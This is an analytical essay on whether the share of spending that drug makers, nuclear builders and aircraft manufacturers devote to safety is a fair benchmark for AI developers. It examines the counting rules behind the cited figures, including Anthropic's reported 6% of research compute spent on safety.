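# Whether Safety Spending in Nuclear Power, Aviation and Pharmaceuticals Is a Valid Benchmark for AI Developers

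## What a safety spending ratio is and how it is used to judge AI developers

A safety spending ratio is the share of a stated total, such as a research budget, that an organisation devotes to safety, measured in money, staff or equipment. AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Critics compare their ratios with those of older industries with dangerous products, mostly drug makers, aircraft builders and nuclear operators, and conclude that AI developers spend far too little. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* (mxschons, 2024), written by a physician with clinical trial experience, puts quality and safety at 50–90% of the drug industry's research and development costs, against a low single-digit percentage at AI companies. Prominent researchers have asked AI developers to devote at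 least a third of their research and development budgets to safety.

The AI side of that comparison rested largely on outsiders' estimates until September 2026, when Anthropic published its own figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a breakdown of the company's compute, the computing power it uses to train, study and run its models. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in one sample week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. The gap between this 6% and the 50–90% looks enormous, and how much it means depends on what each figure counts and on an argument that people who quote the figures seldom state in full.

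### Numerator and denominator

Six percent of what? Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies publish audited reports of where their compute goes, and they give an invented company as an example. It spends 64% of its compute on capability research (work that makes models more able) and 4% on research that does not. Another 4% runs classifiers, which are programs that check customers' requests for misuse. Serving customers takes 19%, a further 2% serves customers in a way that also feeds back into training, and 7% sits idle. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the non-capability research is safety research. The company then has at least four safety spending ratios:

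| Numerator | Denominator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Non-capability research (4) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Non-capability research (4) | Research compute (68) | 5.9% |
| Non-capability research and misuse classifiers (8) | All compute (100) | 8% |
| Non-capability research and misuse classifiers (8) | Research compute plus classifiers (72) | 11.1% |

The highest figure, 11%, is nearly three times the lowest, 4%, even though the company's use of its chips is the same in both cases. A critic of the company could truthfully quote the lower figure and its press office the higher one.

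Measuring money or staff instead of compute would give a different ratio. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic cautions that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. The ratio also depends on how a company classifies dual-use work, which makes a model both safer and more capable. Anthropic's 6% excludes work that served both aims equally, which it counted as capability work. A company that counted some of that work as safety could report a higher share for the same research.

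A ratio can also mislead if its terms are written in the wrong order. mxschons recommends a minimum of "1:10 (training costs to assurance measures)" for AI. Read literally, that means spending ten dollars on assurance for every dollar on training, or about 91% of the combined total. But mxschons also describes the suggestion as below one third, so the intended ratio must be the reverse, with assurance at about 9%.

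The ratio can also fall while safety spending rises. If a developer doubles its safety budget while its training costs quadruple, its ratio falls by close to half. Raising the ratio takes resources from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an AI company under a regulator, centers on this tradeoff. Extra compute for safety can come from serving customers or from capability research, and the choice affects how soon more capable models arrive. Two developers could therefore report the same rise in their safety ratio with quite different effects on the speed of capability work.

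### Three uses of a benchmark

People quote these ratios for three purposes, which need different evidence.

One use of the ratio is to describe what companies currently do. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) opens by asking what share of AI companies' research should go to safety, but defers that question and takes up the easier one of what the share is, using the companies' publications. A description needs the same counting rule on both sides of the comparison, which is hard to achieve. A commenter on the paper objected that the leading companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. If so, counting papers overstates the safety share.

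A norm goes further by specifying what developers ought to spend. Using the drug industry's figures to recommend a minimum for AI turns a description into a norm, and the call for one third is a norm from the start. Counting rules alone cannot justify a norm. Its supporters also have to explain why the older industry spends the right amount and why that reason applies to AI.

A binding minimum is a share that a regulator, a contract or a company's own charter enforces. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed minimum compute shares for transparent safety research and for customers. Anthropic has discussed reserving resources for safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), but that is a much weaker step than accepting a legal minimum. A binding minimum needs everything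 a norm needs, plus a definition of safety that an auditor can check and a company cannot satisfy by relabelling other work, so a figure that is good enough to describe an industry may be useless in a law.

### Assurance work, safety research and what AI safety consists of

Assurance work is the testing, documentation and inspection that show a product meets a stated requirement. At a car's yearly inspection, for example, a mechanic tests the brakes, compares the result with the legal requirement and signs a certificate. The mechanic can quote a price in advance because the standard for good brakes and the way to test them are already settled. Safety research is work to find methods of making a system safe where no accepted method exists. Before anti-lock brakes, engineers knew that a car's wheels could lock on an icy road and send it sliding, but they had no dependable way to prevent it.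 When they began looking for one, nobody could have told them what percentage of the car maker's budget would be enough.

The older industries have well-developed systems of assurance. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, compared nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation and found a common pattern: government agencies define how much risk is acceptable, developers must demonstrate that their products stay within it, usually through tests for predefined conditions, and outside inspectors check. AI relies mostly on self-governance and voluntary commitments, with loosely defined conditions for action. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists research and assurance as separate goals. One goal is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", which implies that the research is unfinished. Another is that safety becomes a universal practice backed by law.

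AI safety work covers several different activities. Alignment research looks for ways to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend, even when nobody is watching, and interpretability research aims to explain what happens inside the model. Testing for dangerous abilities checks whether a model could, for example, help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has piloted such risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Safeguards are the refusals and misuse classifiers meant to stop people from abusing a model. Monitoring tracks what models do once they are in use. Anthropic, for example, screens the actions of its internal AI agents before they take effect, and in August 2026 its system blocked about one decision in 47,000. Security protects the model from theft, including by hostile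 states.

Much of this falls between assurance and research. Testing for dangerous abilities looks like assurance because it involves a test and a result, but the methods are new, and as mxschons points out, one team's failure to elicit a dangerous ability from a model does not show that the next team will fail too. Press reports also blur the categories. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* described Anthropic's safety compute as going to "safety monitoring", which is one of the six or so activities above. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives the wider list of alignment, interpretability and evaluation.

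### The benchmark argument

Written out, the reasoning from the older industries to AI goes like this:

1. Industry X spends a share *s* of its resources on safety.
2. That share is about right for the hazard in industry X.
3. AI is at least as hazardous as industry X.
4. Money buys safety in AI as it does in industry X.
5. So AI developers should spend at least *s* on safety.

Premise 1 is an accounting claim, and it is false if *s* includes work that the industry would pay for anyway. A clinical trial, for example, tests both whether a drug works and whether it harms people. mxschons counts trials and failed drug candidates towards the 50–90% and concedes that the costs are hard to separate. Counting only the work that safety alone requires will give a lower figure, perhaps a much lower one.

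An industry can also spend the wrong amount on safety, which would make premise 2 false. It might spend too little, as industries have often done before a disaster, or too much. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the companion website of a book that opposes building superhuman AI, presents air traffic control as a model of seriousness but grants in a footnote that flying may be safer than is good for us. Looser rules on pilot training and spare fuel would make tickets cheaper, more people would fly instead of driving, and fewer might die overall. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a report of discussions at the AI Action Summit, treats "how safe is safe enough?" as a value judgement. If the governments in Özcan's comparison set the acceptable risk and companies then pay whatever it costs to comply, *s* is a by-product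 of that judgement, not a share that anyone chose.

Premise 3 is the most loudly disputed in public. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, quoted in Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, warning of a real risk that AI capabilities will outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". President Trump has dismissed such fears as a hoax. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, argues that AI firms use unproven warnings of extinction to hold back smaller rivals and gain influence over regulation. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* takes a conditional view. It accepts that the stakes are manageable if AI stays a useful but limited tool, and argues for much higher safety spending on the assumption that it won't.

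For premise 3, the evidence on aviation is an accident record, while the evidence on catastrophic harm from AI is expert judgement. The United States had about one fatal aviation accident per twenty million flight hours over two decades. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which experts gave five AI risks more than a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes even if society takes pragmatic measures against them. Those estimates are alarming, but two of the five risks are environmental harm and inequality with unemployment, which a larger alignment team would do little to reduce. The accident record is also a flawed measure, because it shows how dangerous flying is after decades of safety spending, and premise 3 depends on how dangerous each technology would be without that spending.

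Premise 4 is false if AI developers cannot reliably buy more safety with more money. An aircraft builder can pay for another thousand hours of a test that everyone accepts as useful, but an AI developer often has no equivalent test to buy. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic is "least certain" about whether anyone can solve the alignment problem if AI systems come to improve themselves without human help. The premise could also fail because safety research becomes much cheaper. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine AI agents worked on an open-ended safety research problem for a cumulative 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week. The result covers only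 one task, and the company that ran the experiment also sells the agents. Still, if such results became common, safety might improve even as its share of spending fell. In either case, a developer could not use the drug industry's share to decide how much to spend.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion requires the further assumption that hazard should determine the *share* of a budget spent on safety rather than the amount. By mxschons's rough figures, a new airliner costs $10 billion to develop and a new drug costs $1 billion, so 5% of the airliner's budget is the same amount as 50% of the drug's, $500 million. A more dangerous product with a larger total budget could therefore get more safety work from a smaller share. This could apply to AI, since training the largest models is very expensive.

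The main positions in the debate part company over these steps.

- The ratio shows neglect: Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimates the staff in safety roles and finds the investment in them close to a rounding error beside the money that goes into more powerful models.
- The ratio compares unlike things, because the older industries' figures mix safety with quality and effectiveness, and because drug testing was never built to stop people from using a product against others.
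- Unsolved problems call for a larger share than the industries spend, since a developer without a working method has to pay for the search as well as for the checks.
- Standards and outcomes should be the test, whatever they cost to meet: Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss thresholds that state directly how much risk is too much, in the way that NASA accepts at most a 1-in-270 chance that a crewed launch kills its crew.

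## What the figures for drugs, nuclear power and aviation measure

Drug makers, nuclear builders and aircraft manufacturers do not record all their safety spending in one account, so every share quoted for them depends on which costs someone chose to count. Drugs are the easiest case to check, because researchers have published what each stage of development costs. The best-known study of safety and construction cost in nuclear power covers a much narrower question than the one critics of AI companies are asking. The aviation figures compared with AI in this debate are rough guesses.

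### Where the 50–90% for drugs comes from

*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* breaks down the spending on a drug that costs $1 billion to develop. About $330 million goes to candidates that fail. Preclinical work, meaning laboratory tests, animal experiments and small early batches of the drug, costs $225 million, and clinical trials cost $335 million. Working out how to manufacture the drug costs another $100 million, of which about $66 million goes to meeting strict quality and testing rules.

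Trials and manufacturing quality make up 40% of the billion. Adding failed candidates raises the share to 73%, and adding all the preclinical work raises it to 96%. So even the lower bound of 50% requires counting more than trials and quality control as safety. At the upper end, almost everything a drug company does before it sells a drug counts as safety work. mxschons more or less accepts this, arguing that "virtually everything revolves around the central dogma of producing a safe and reliable drug". But a reliable drug is one that works, and companies would want to know that even if no drug had ever hurt anyone.

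The billion also includes the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere during the decade or so that development takes. mxschons attributes 25–50% of the cost in each category to it. This forgone return is a real cost of slow testing, but it isn't money that anyone spent on tests.

The AI figures are calculated differently. mxschons puts training at 95% or more of the cost of deploying a model, and bases the low single-digit share for safety testing on statements from unnamed industry insiders. For drugs, the numerator includes abandoned candidates and tests of effectiveness. AI developers also abandon training runs and test how well their models perform, but mxschons counts neither as safety. The denominator for drugs is all the research and development behind an approved drug, while for AI it is the cost of training and deploying a model.

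### Trials counted in full, by half, and for safety alone

Most of the dispute over the drug figure is about trials. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* describes the usual sequence. Phase 1 tests a drug's safety on 100 people or fewer, usually healthy volunteers. Phase 2 gives it to between 100 and 500 patients who have the disease. Phase 3 examines both safety and effectiveness, typically in thousands of patients. Phase 4 trials take place after the drug goes on sale.

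Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of each stage of drug development in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*. They took the price per patient from databases of contracts that drug companies had negotiated for their trials, and combined it with the usual number of patients and trials. The average new drug cost $172.7 million in cash, $515.8 million including candidates that failed, and $879.3 million including the cost of capital as well.

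These adjustments also change each stage's share of the total, because failures are concentrated in the early stages. At the success rates Sertkaya and colleagues use, for every drug that reaches the market, a company tests about twelve candidates in the laboratory and in animals, about eight in phase 1 and fewer than two in phase 3. Laboratory and animal work costs $11.8 million per candidate, but about $139 million per approved drug. Phase 3 costs $89.3 million per candidate and about $154 million per approved drug. The cost of capital increases the share of early work further, since a company waits seven to ten years for a return on that money.

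The table below shows how much of these costs counts as safety spending under four definitions. The rows for all trials and for half of them use the published stage shares. The phase 1 figures use the same method with that phase's published costs and success rates.

| What counts as safety | Cash cost of one successful drug | With failed candidates | With failed candidates and cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
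| All trials, phases 1 to 4 | 92% | 68% | 57% |
| Half of all trials | 46% | 34% | 29% |
| Phase 1 trials only | 4% | 11% | 13% |
| Phase 1 trials and half of laboratory and animal work | 8% | 24% | 33% |

If all trials are counted, the range is 57–92%, very close to mxschons's 50–90%. His range is therefore a good estimate of what the industry spends on testing its drugs, but it is much too high for safety spending unless testing whether a drug works counts as a safety measure.

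The safety-only rows are less certain. They count all of phase 1 as safety work, although it also helps to settle the dose. The last row assumes that half of laboratory and animal work is toxicology (testing whether a substance is poisonous), and that fraction is a guess. Both rows also leave out safety work in the later trials, such as blood tests, reports of side effects and independent safety boards. If that work made up a tenth of the cost of later trials, the safety share would rise by about nine percentage points on the cash basis and six with failures included.

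Better bookkeeping would narrow the range, but it would not settle how to divide a phase 3 trial between safety and efficacy. Suppose a company plans three such trials with 630 patients each, which is close to the average. If the regulator no longer cared about side effects, the company would still need almost all of this testing to show that the drug works. If the regulator cared only about side effects, the company would still need a large number of patients, because rare harms show up only in large groups. mxschons uses the statistical rule of thumb that if none of 3,000 people suffers a particular harm, one can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1 in 1,000.

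Dropping safety from the trial's aims would save the company almost nothing, yet a trial for safety alone would cost almost as much as the full one. Economists call this a joint cost, and attributing half of it to safety is no better justified than attributing a third. The low rows of the table show how much extra drug makers pay because their products must be safe, while the top row shows how much of the budget goes to work that could reveal a danger. Critics of AI companies tend to quote the top row as though it measured the extra cost.

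### Failed drugs and the quality of the data

Failed candidates account for much of the cost of developing a drug. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, surveyed ten companies about 106 randomly selected drugs and put the cost of an approved drug at $1,395 million, excluding the cost of capital. Their estimate includes $965 million for trials and $430 million for work before human testing. Love (2016), in *The 2016 Tufts estimates of the risk adjusted out-of-pocket costs*, divided the trial costs into $339 million for the successful drug's own trials and $626 million for trials of candidates that failed.

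Only part of the $626 million is a cost of safety. *The ascendance of microphysiological systems to solve the drug testing dilemma* puts the share of candidates that companies withdraw over safety concerns at about half. *Predicting cytotoxicity from heterogeneous data sources with Bayesian learning* attributes the failure of about a third of drugs in trials to toxicity. Both papers give these figures only in passing, so neither is strong evidence. If failures cost roughly the same whatever their cause, the two figures would assign $210–310 million to safety, or 15–22% of the $1,395 million total. The rest of the $626 million went on drugs that did not work well enough or that companies dropped for other reasons. Even the $210–310 million overstates the cost of safety, since a company that abandons a toxic drug in phase 3 has usually paid for a good deal of evidence on whether the drug works.

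The underlying data also have weaknesses. DiMasi and colleagues use confidential company figures that outsiders cannot check, and drug companies partly fund the Tufts University centre that runs the research, though they did not fund this study. The researchers could not separate the cost of finding new drugs from the cost of preclinical safety tests. Some companies also could not separate the cost of long-term animal tests for cancer and birth defects from the cost of clinical trials, so the "clinical" total includes some work done purely for safety.

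Love, writing for the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International, objects that the preclinical figure is an assumption with no project-level data behind it. The criticism is fair about the lack of project-level data, but DiMasi and colleagues did base the figure on the companies' yearly spending totals for work before and during human trials. Assuming a five-year lag between the two, they calculated a preclinical share of 30.8%. Lags of four and six years gave 32.2% and 28.9%.

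Love also doubts that trials cost as much as DiMasi and colleagues report, and later evidence supports him. Sertkaya and colleagues put the cash cost of one drug's trials at $117.4 million, about a third of the earlier study's $339 million. Trials make up almost the same share of the cost in both studies, 69% once regulatory review and phase 4 are left out, but this doesn't confirm the share, because Sertkaya and colleagues took the ratio of preclinical to clinical costs from the earlier study.

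The companies' trade association provides a more independent check. PhRMA (2022) reports that its members spent $102.3 billion on research and development, with 62% going to trials in phases 1 to 4 and 14.7% to preclinical work. The companies left 18.2% uncategorised. This breakdown doesn't label any spending as safety either, but the 62% falls inside the table's range for all trials, so the broad picture does not depend on one confidential survey.

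The figure shrinks again when it is measured against sales instead of research spending. Sertkaya and colleagues found that large drug companies spent 19.3% of their sales on research and development in 2019. If trials take 62% of that, they cost about 12% of sales, and counting half of them as safety gives 6%. A critic who compares a drug company's trials as a share of research spending with an AI company's safety work as a share of total spending exaggerates the gap several times over.

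Drug companies pay for most of this at first and try to recover the money through the price of the drugs that succeed. Taxpayers contribute too. *Spending on Phased Clinical Development of Approved Drugs* found that the US National Institutes of Health spent an average of $49 million per drug on phase 1 to 3 trials, about a tenth of what industry spent. This ratio fell from about a quarter in phase 1 to about 4% in phase 3. Love adds that a tax credit for rare-disease drugs refunded half the cost of qualifying trials and applied to some extent to 47% of the new drugs approved in 2015.

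### What safety adds to the cost of a nuclear plant

The cost of safety in a nuclear plant is part of the cost of building it, including the thickness of the walls, the paperwork for welds and the hours crews spend waiting for inspectors. To report safety spending separately, a builder would have to decide how thick the walls would have been without safety requirements.

In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) asked why American plants had become more expensive and how much of the increase they could trace to safety requirements. They chose to study the containment building in detail. This airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor keeps radioactive material in during an accident and protects the reactor from impacts such as a plane crash. Its simple shape also made its dimensions easy to read from published drawings.

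They began by writing the building's direct cost, meaning materials and the labour to install them, as a sum over its materials:

cost per watt = Σ (V / Q) × (f × p + w / v)

V is the volume of the structure made with a given material, and Q is the plant's electrical output. The material fills a fraction f of that volume and has a price p. The builder pays an hourly wage w, and workers install a volume v per hour. Slower work lowers v, which raises the labour cost per cubic metre even if wages stay the same.

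Dividing the increase among these variables was harder, because they multiply one another. Suppose the labour cost of some concrete rises from $100 to $240 because productivity halves and wages go up by 20%. Slower work alone would have added $100 and higher wages alone $20. The remaining $20 arises only because both happened together. Eash-Gates and colleagues divide the whole increase in proportion to the logarithm of each change, so that the parts add up to the total. In this example, about $111 of the $140 is assigned to productivity and $29 to wages.

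In the last step, the researchers used their judgement to link each variable to causes, drawing on engineering knowledge, patents and journal articles. One cause was research and development, such as a new design. Another was the interruption of building work by safety supervision, quality assurance and government inspectors. They also included declines in workers' performance that no rule had required, which might come from low morale or missing tools, and outside changes, such as in the price of concrete.

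Safety interruptions accounted for roughly 30% of the increase in the building's direct cost between 1976 and 2017. Research and development accounted for about another 30%, and declining performance accounted for most of the rest. In its report on the study, MIT News described changes in safety regulation as only one of many factors behind the extra cost.

The 30% is a share of the increase in the building's cost, so it would be badly wrong to quote it as "safety is 30% of the cost of nuclear power". The building's cost more than doubled over the period. If it had exactly doubled, 30% of the increase would be 15% of the final cost. The building's direct cost was also only 3–4% of total plant cost in 1976 and 1987.

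In other respects 30% is too low. The containment building exists largely to protect people from the reactor, so one could reasonably count nearly all of its cost as safety spending, including the part builders were already paying for in 1976. The research and development category also contains safety work. After 1987 the manufacturer Westinghouse adopted a design that cools the reactor by natural air flow, so the plant depends less on its operators in an emergency. The design needed a steel shell five times as thick, and the extra thickness was the largest single source of added cost. Eash-Gates and colleagues put that cost under research and development because Westinghouse was also pursuing a simpler design that would be easier to build, but they say they could not cleanly separate the safety part.

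For whole plants, the evidence is much less precise. Eash-Gates and colleagues compared 61 categories of cost for one standard Westinghouse design and found that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. The final update of the government database they used, from 1988, attributes the increase to a rapid growth in safety rules and the redesigns and rework that followed. It also mentions low morale and managers preoccupied with inspections. Nobody has estimated how much each factor contributed. Some of the waste had little to do with safety. In a survey of workers at six plants, missing materials and tools accounted for 27% of unproductive time.

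These comparisons leave out interest because the study uses "overnight" costs, which are calculated as if the plant were built in a single night. For plants begun in the mid-1970s, interest made up about 65% of the full cost. A safety rule that delays a half-built plant by a year can therefore be very expensive without adding much to the overnight figure. Construction costs also exclude the guards, drills and inspections at operating plants, and the research from which engineers first learned how reactors behave.

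The company that owns a nuclear plant pays for construction and tries to recover the money from its electricity customers, but it does not carry the whole risk of an accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for radiological damage in the United States at the maximum insurance available to it. People outside the industry could therefore bear large losses above the cap, which appear in no operator's safety budget.

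### The aviation figures

mxschons offers two aviation figures. Testing and certification consume "hundreds of millions of dollars" of the $10 billion or more that a new airliner costs to develop. A few lines later, the ratio of testing and quality assurance to manufacturing is "closer to 1:1". Neither figure comes with a source, and mxschons describes the investigation behind them as brief and the ratio as in need of a deeper look.

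The lower figure, $200 million to $900 million out of $10 billion, is 2–9%, while a ratio of 1:1 is 50%. Both could be roughly right if the lower one covers only the formal test programme for the regulator and the higher one includes all the checking engineers do while designing and building the aircraft. mxschons does say that safety and quality assurance are part of every step of development. But then a critic of AI companies can choose a benchmark of 5% or 50% for the same industry, with no data behind either. Both figures are placeholders until someone supplies a breakdown from an actual aircraft programme.

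The cost of checking flight software may be easier to isolate, because checking is a distinct activity with written rules. Kierans and colleagues describe the main standard, DO-178C, which requires documentation and traceability throughout the life of the software. Traceability means that an auditor can follow a requirement, such as a limit on how steeply the aircraft may climb, to the code that implements it and the tests that check that code. The US Federal Aviation Administration and its European counterpart audit the results.

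DO-178C prescribes tasks and evidence, not a percentage of the budget. The share of a project they take up depends mainly on what would happen if the software failed, since the standard requires more for a flight control system than for software whose failure would be a nuisance. A single share for "flight software" would average over programs that need very different amounts of checking. It would also be of little use for judging the rest of the aircraft, because engineers test wings, engines and doors by other methods.

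Even a perfect breakdown of development costs would leave out the earlier work that led to the industry's present standards. The investigation of the Comet, an early jet airliner whose cabins broke apart in flight, was expensive, but manufacturers today don't have to pay for it.

### Who carries the cost

A passenger's safety depends on spending by many organisations. The manufacturer pays to design and test the aircraft. Airlines pay for maintenance, pilot training and spare fuel for as long as the aircraft flies, which can be several decades. Taxpayers and passengers, in some combination, pay for air traffic control and for the government's regulator and accident investigators. The manufacturer's ratio includes only the spending on design and testing.

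Companies can also move costs among themselves. A manufacturer might spend more on a new model so that it handles like the old one, which saves airlines from retraining their pilots. The manufacturer's safety ratio may then rise and the airlines' may fall, without any change in how safe flying is. The reverse happens when a manufacturer leaves a hazard for pilots to manage and airlines have to train them for longer.

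Drug trials also involve outside bodies. mxschons lists contract research organisations that manage the trials, ethics committees that review them, independent boards that watch for harm, and the doctors who treat the patients. The drug company pays many of these bills, so they appear in its research costs. But after approval, the regulator's database of suspected side effects depends partly on reports from doctors and patients, and drug companies' accounts don't include the time those people spend on them.

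If the aviation figure includes spending by airlines and governments, the AI figure should include what customers spend on checking the models they buy and what public institutes spend on testing them. If the AI figure covers only the developer's own budget, it should be compared with a figure for the aircraft manufacturer alone. The published comparison's figure for the manufacturer is a guess of somewhere between 2% and 50%.

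The table lists the main figures for the three industries. Those with the best data measure something other than safety spending, and attempts to isolate safety spending depend on assumptions.

| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Who pays | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, 50–90% (mxschons) | Trials, animal studies, failed candidates and manufacturing quality | Research and development per approved drug | Drug company | Fair as a cost of testing, too high as a cost of safety |
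| Drugs, 57–92% (from Sertkaya and colleagues) | All trials, phases 1 to 4 | Cost per approved drug, on three bases | Mostly the drug company, with some public money | Good for trials; preclinical costs borrowed from an older study |
| Drugs, 4–33% (from Sertkaya and colleagues) | Phase 1 trials, with or without half of laboratory and animal work | Cost per approved drug, on three bases | Mostly the drug company, with some public money | Weak, because the split rests on assumptions |
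| Drugs, 69% (DiMasi and colleagues) | Trials in phases 1 to 3, including failed candidates | Cost before approval, without the cost of capital | Drug company | Large survey, but confidential data |
| Drugs, 62% (PhRMA) | All trials, phases 1 to 4 | Members' total research and development | Member companies | Self-reported, with 18% uncategorised |
| Nuclear, about 30% (Eash-Gates and colleagues) | Safety-related interruption of building work | Increase in the direct cost of the containment building, 1976–2017 | Plant owner, then electricity customers | Explicit method with some judgement; says nothing direct about a whole plant |
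| Aviation, 2–9% (from mxschons) | Testing and certification | Development of a new airliner | Manufacturer | Guess without a source |
| Aviation, about 1:1 (mxschons) | Testing and quality assurance | Manufacturing | Manufacturer | Guess without a source |

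## Measuring the safety share at an AI developer

An AI developer's safety share is hard to measure for much the same reason as an aircraft maker's. Most of the money goes to computing power and salaries, and the same chips and people may work on safety one day and on something else the next. In 2026, Anthropic published a breakdown of its own compute, and a business intelligence firm searched public profiles for safety staff at four developers. Neither count is in money, so neither can be compared directly with a drug company's research budget.

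### What the 6% and the 12% cover

Anthropic released its figures on 17 September 2026. The 6% safety share covers research compute in a single week, 13–20 July. The safety share of research done by AI agents was about 12%. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, running programs and reading the results, while people set the goal and supervise.

Soni and Business Today give the 12% as the share of AI-driven research compute that went to safety. So do a Spanish-language report, Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), and a Chinese one, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Only EconoTimes gives it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven research of any kind. The first reading is very probably right, since four of the five accounts support it.

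The two percentages together limit how much of the research compute the agents can have used. If they had used half of it, their safety work would account for the whole 6%, leaving no safety work in the research that people directed. If they had used a quarter, their safety work would come to 3% of all research compute, and safety would make up 4% of the compute used for research that people directed. So the agents probably used well under half. The better-known figure from the same disclosure, that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research and development, doesn't show how much compute the agents used. Anthropic based it on about 15,000 tasks sampled from work records, Slack messages and other documents, and a task that takes an afternoon on one chip uses far less compute than one that takes a month on thousands.

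Large training runs may explain why the agents' safety share is twice the overall one. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has pointed out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a leading model. If people launch the large training runs and agents mostly run smaller experiments, then counting only the agents' work leaves a great deal of capability compute out of the denominator. The 12% would then reflect the size of the experiments and would not be evidence that automation favours safety.

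Ghaffary's article mislabelled this work as "safety monitoring" and gave the two figures as a range, 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources. The total is narrower than "computing resources", since it leaves out the compute that serves customers. The two figures are also shares of different totals, one of which contains the other, so they do not form a range. Anthropic reported separately on the monitoring of its agents. One of its systems reviews their work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 reach a human reviewer.

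To convert a share of research compute into a share of all compute, outsiders have to estimate how a developer divides its compute between research and other uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates the compute that each of the largest developers uses for research and for inference (running trained models). It distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, because some developers rent most of theirs and others, such as Google DeepMind, receive it from a parent company. An auditor who started from ownership records could therefore use the wrong total when calculating the safety share.

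### How conservative the 6% is

Anthropic calls its figures conservative because of its rule on dual-use work and because it left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers. But the true share could still be below 6%, since the rule covers only work that served both aims equally. A project judged slightly more useful for safety presumably counts entirely as safety. A sceptic would want to know how many projects were close to that line and who classified them.

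Compute is also a poor measure of work that depends on people. Suppose a company has a safety team and a training team, each costing $5 million in salaries. The safety team studies the inner workings of a small model and uses $0.5 million of compute, while the training team tests a new training method and uses $50 million. The safety team has 1% of the compute, 9% of the money and half the staff. It would be misleading to call the company negligent based on the 1%. But the figure would matter a good deal if the safety team had wanted to study a larger model and could not get the chips.

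A single week may also not be typical. For example, if safety work uses 6 units of compute and everything else uses 94, the safety share is 6%. If a large training run then ends and the other work drops to 54 units, the share rises to 10%, even though the safety work hasn't changed. Anthropic describes its measurements as prototypes and says it hopes to keep publishing them. A year of weekly figures would show whether July was normal.

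For now, Anthropic both decides what counts as safety and reports the total. It plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor measurements such as these, and to give them access to its data and systems comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Comparison with other developers will take longer. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method, so if a rival published a figure of 10%, nobody could tell whether it was doing more safety work or defining safety more broadly.

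### Dual-use work: the example of human feedback

The measured safety share depends heavily on counting rules because some work, such as training on human feedback, serves both commercial and safety purposes. In this training, a model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. A second model learns from many thousands of these choices to predict which answers people prefer. The developer then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher on that prediction. This makes the model better at following instructions, which customers will pay for. If the people choosing between answers preferred refusals over dangerous advice, the model also learns to refuse a request for help with a poisoning.

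Imagine a training run of this kind that costs $40 million and uses 80,000 human choices, of which 20,000 concern dangerous requests. Without those 20,000, the run would have cost $34 million. The developer could defend at least four figures for its safety spending:

- $40 million, if all work that makes the model safer counts.
- $10 million, if the cost follows the share of choices that concern danger.
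- $6 million, if only the extra cost of the safety material counts.
- Nothing, under Anthropic's rule, if the company treats the run as one piece of work that served both aims equally.

Even the $6 million figure is debatable. A bank that buys a model for its website doesn't want it to explain poisons to customers, so a developer that cared only about sales would still pay to make the model refuse some requests. The best test in principle is probably to ask what the company would have spent if it had no concern for safety, but this is also the hardest test to apply because nobody can observe that spending.

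Phase 3 drug trials raise the same difficulty, and the 50–90% quoted for the drug industry counts their full cost as safety spending. Under Anthropic's rule, they would presumably count as tests of whether the drug works, and the industry's share would fall to near the strict estimate of 4–33%. That range rests on weak assumptions, but it is a fairer comparison for the 6% than 50–90% is.

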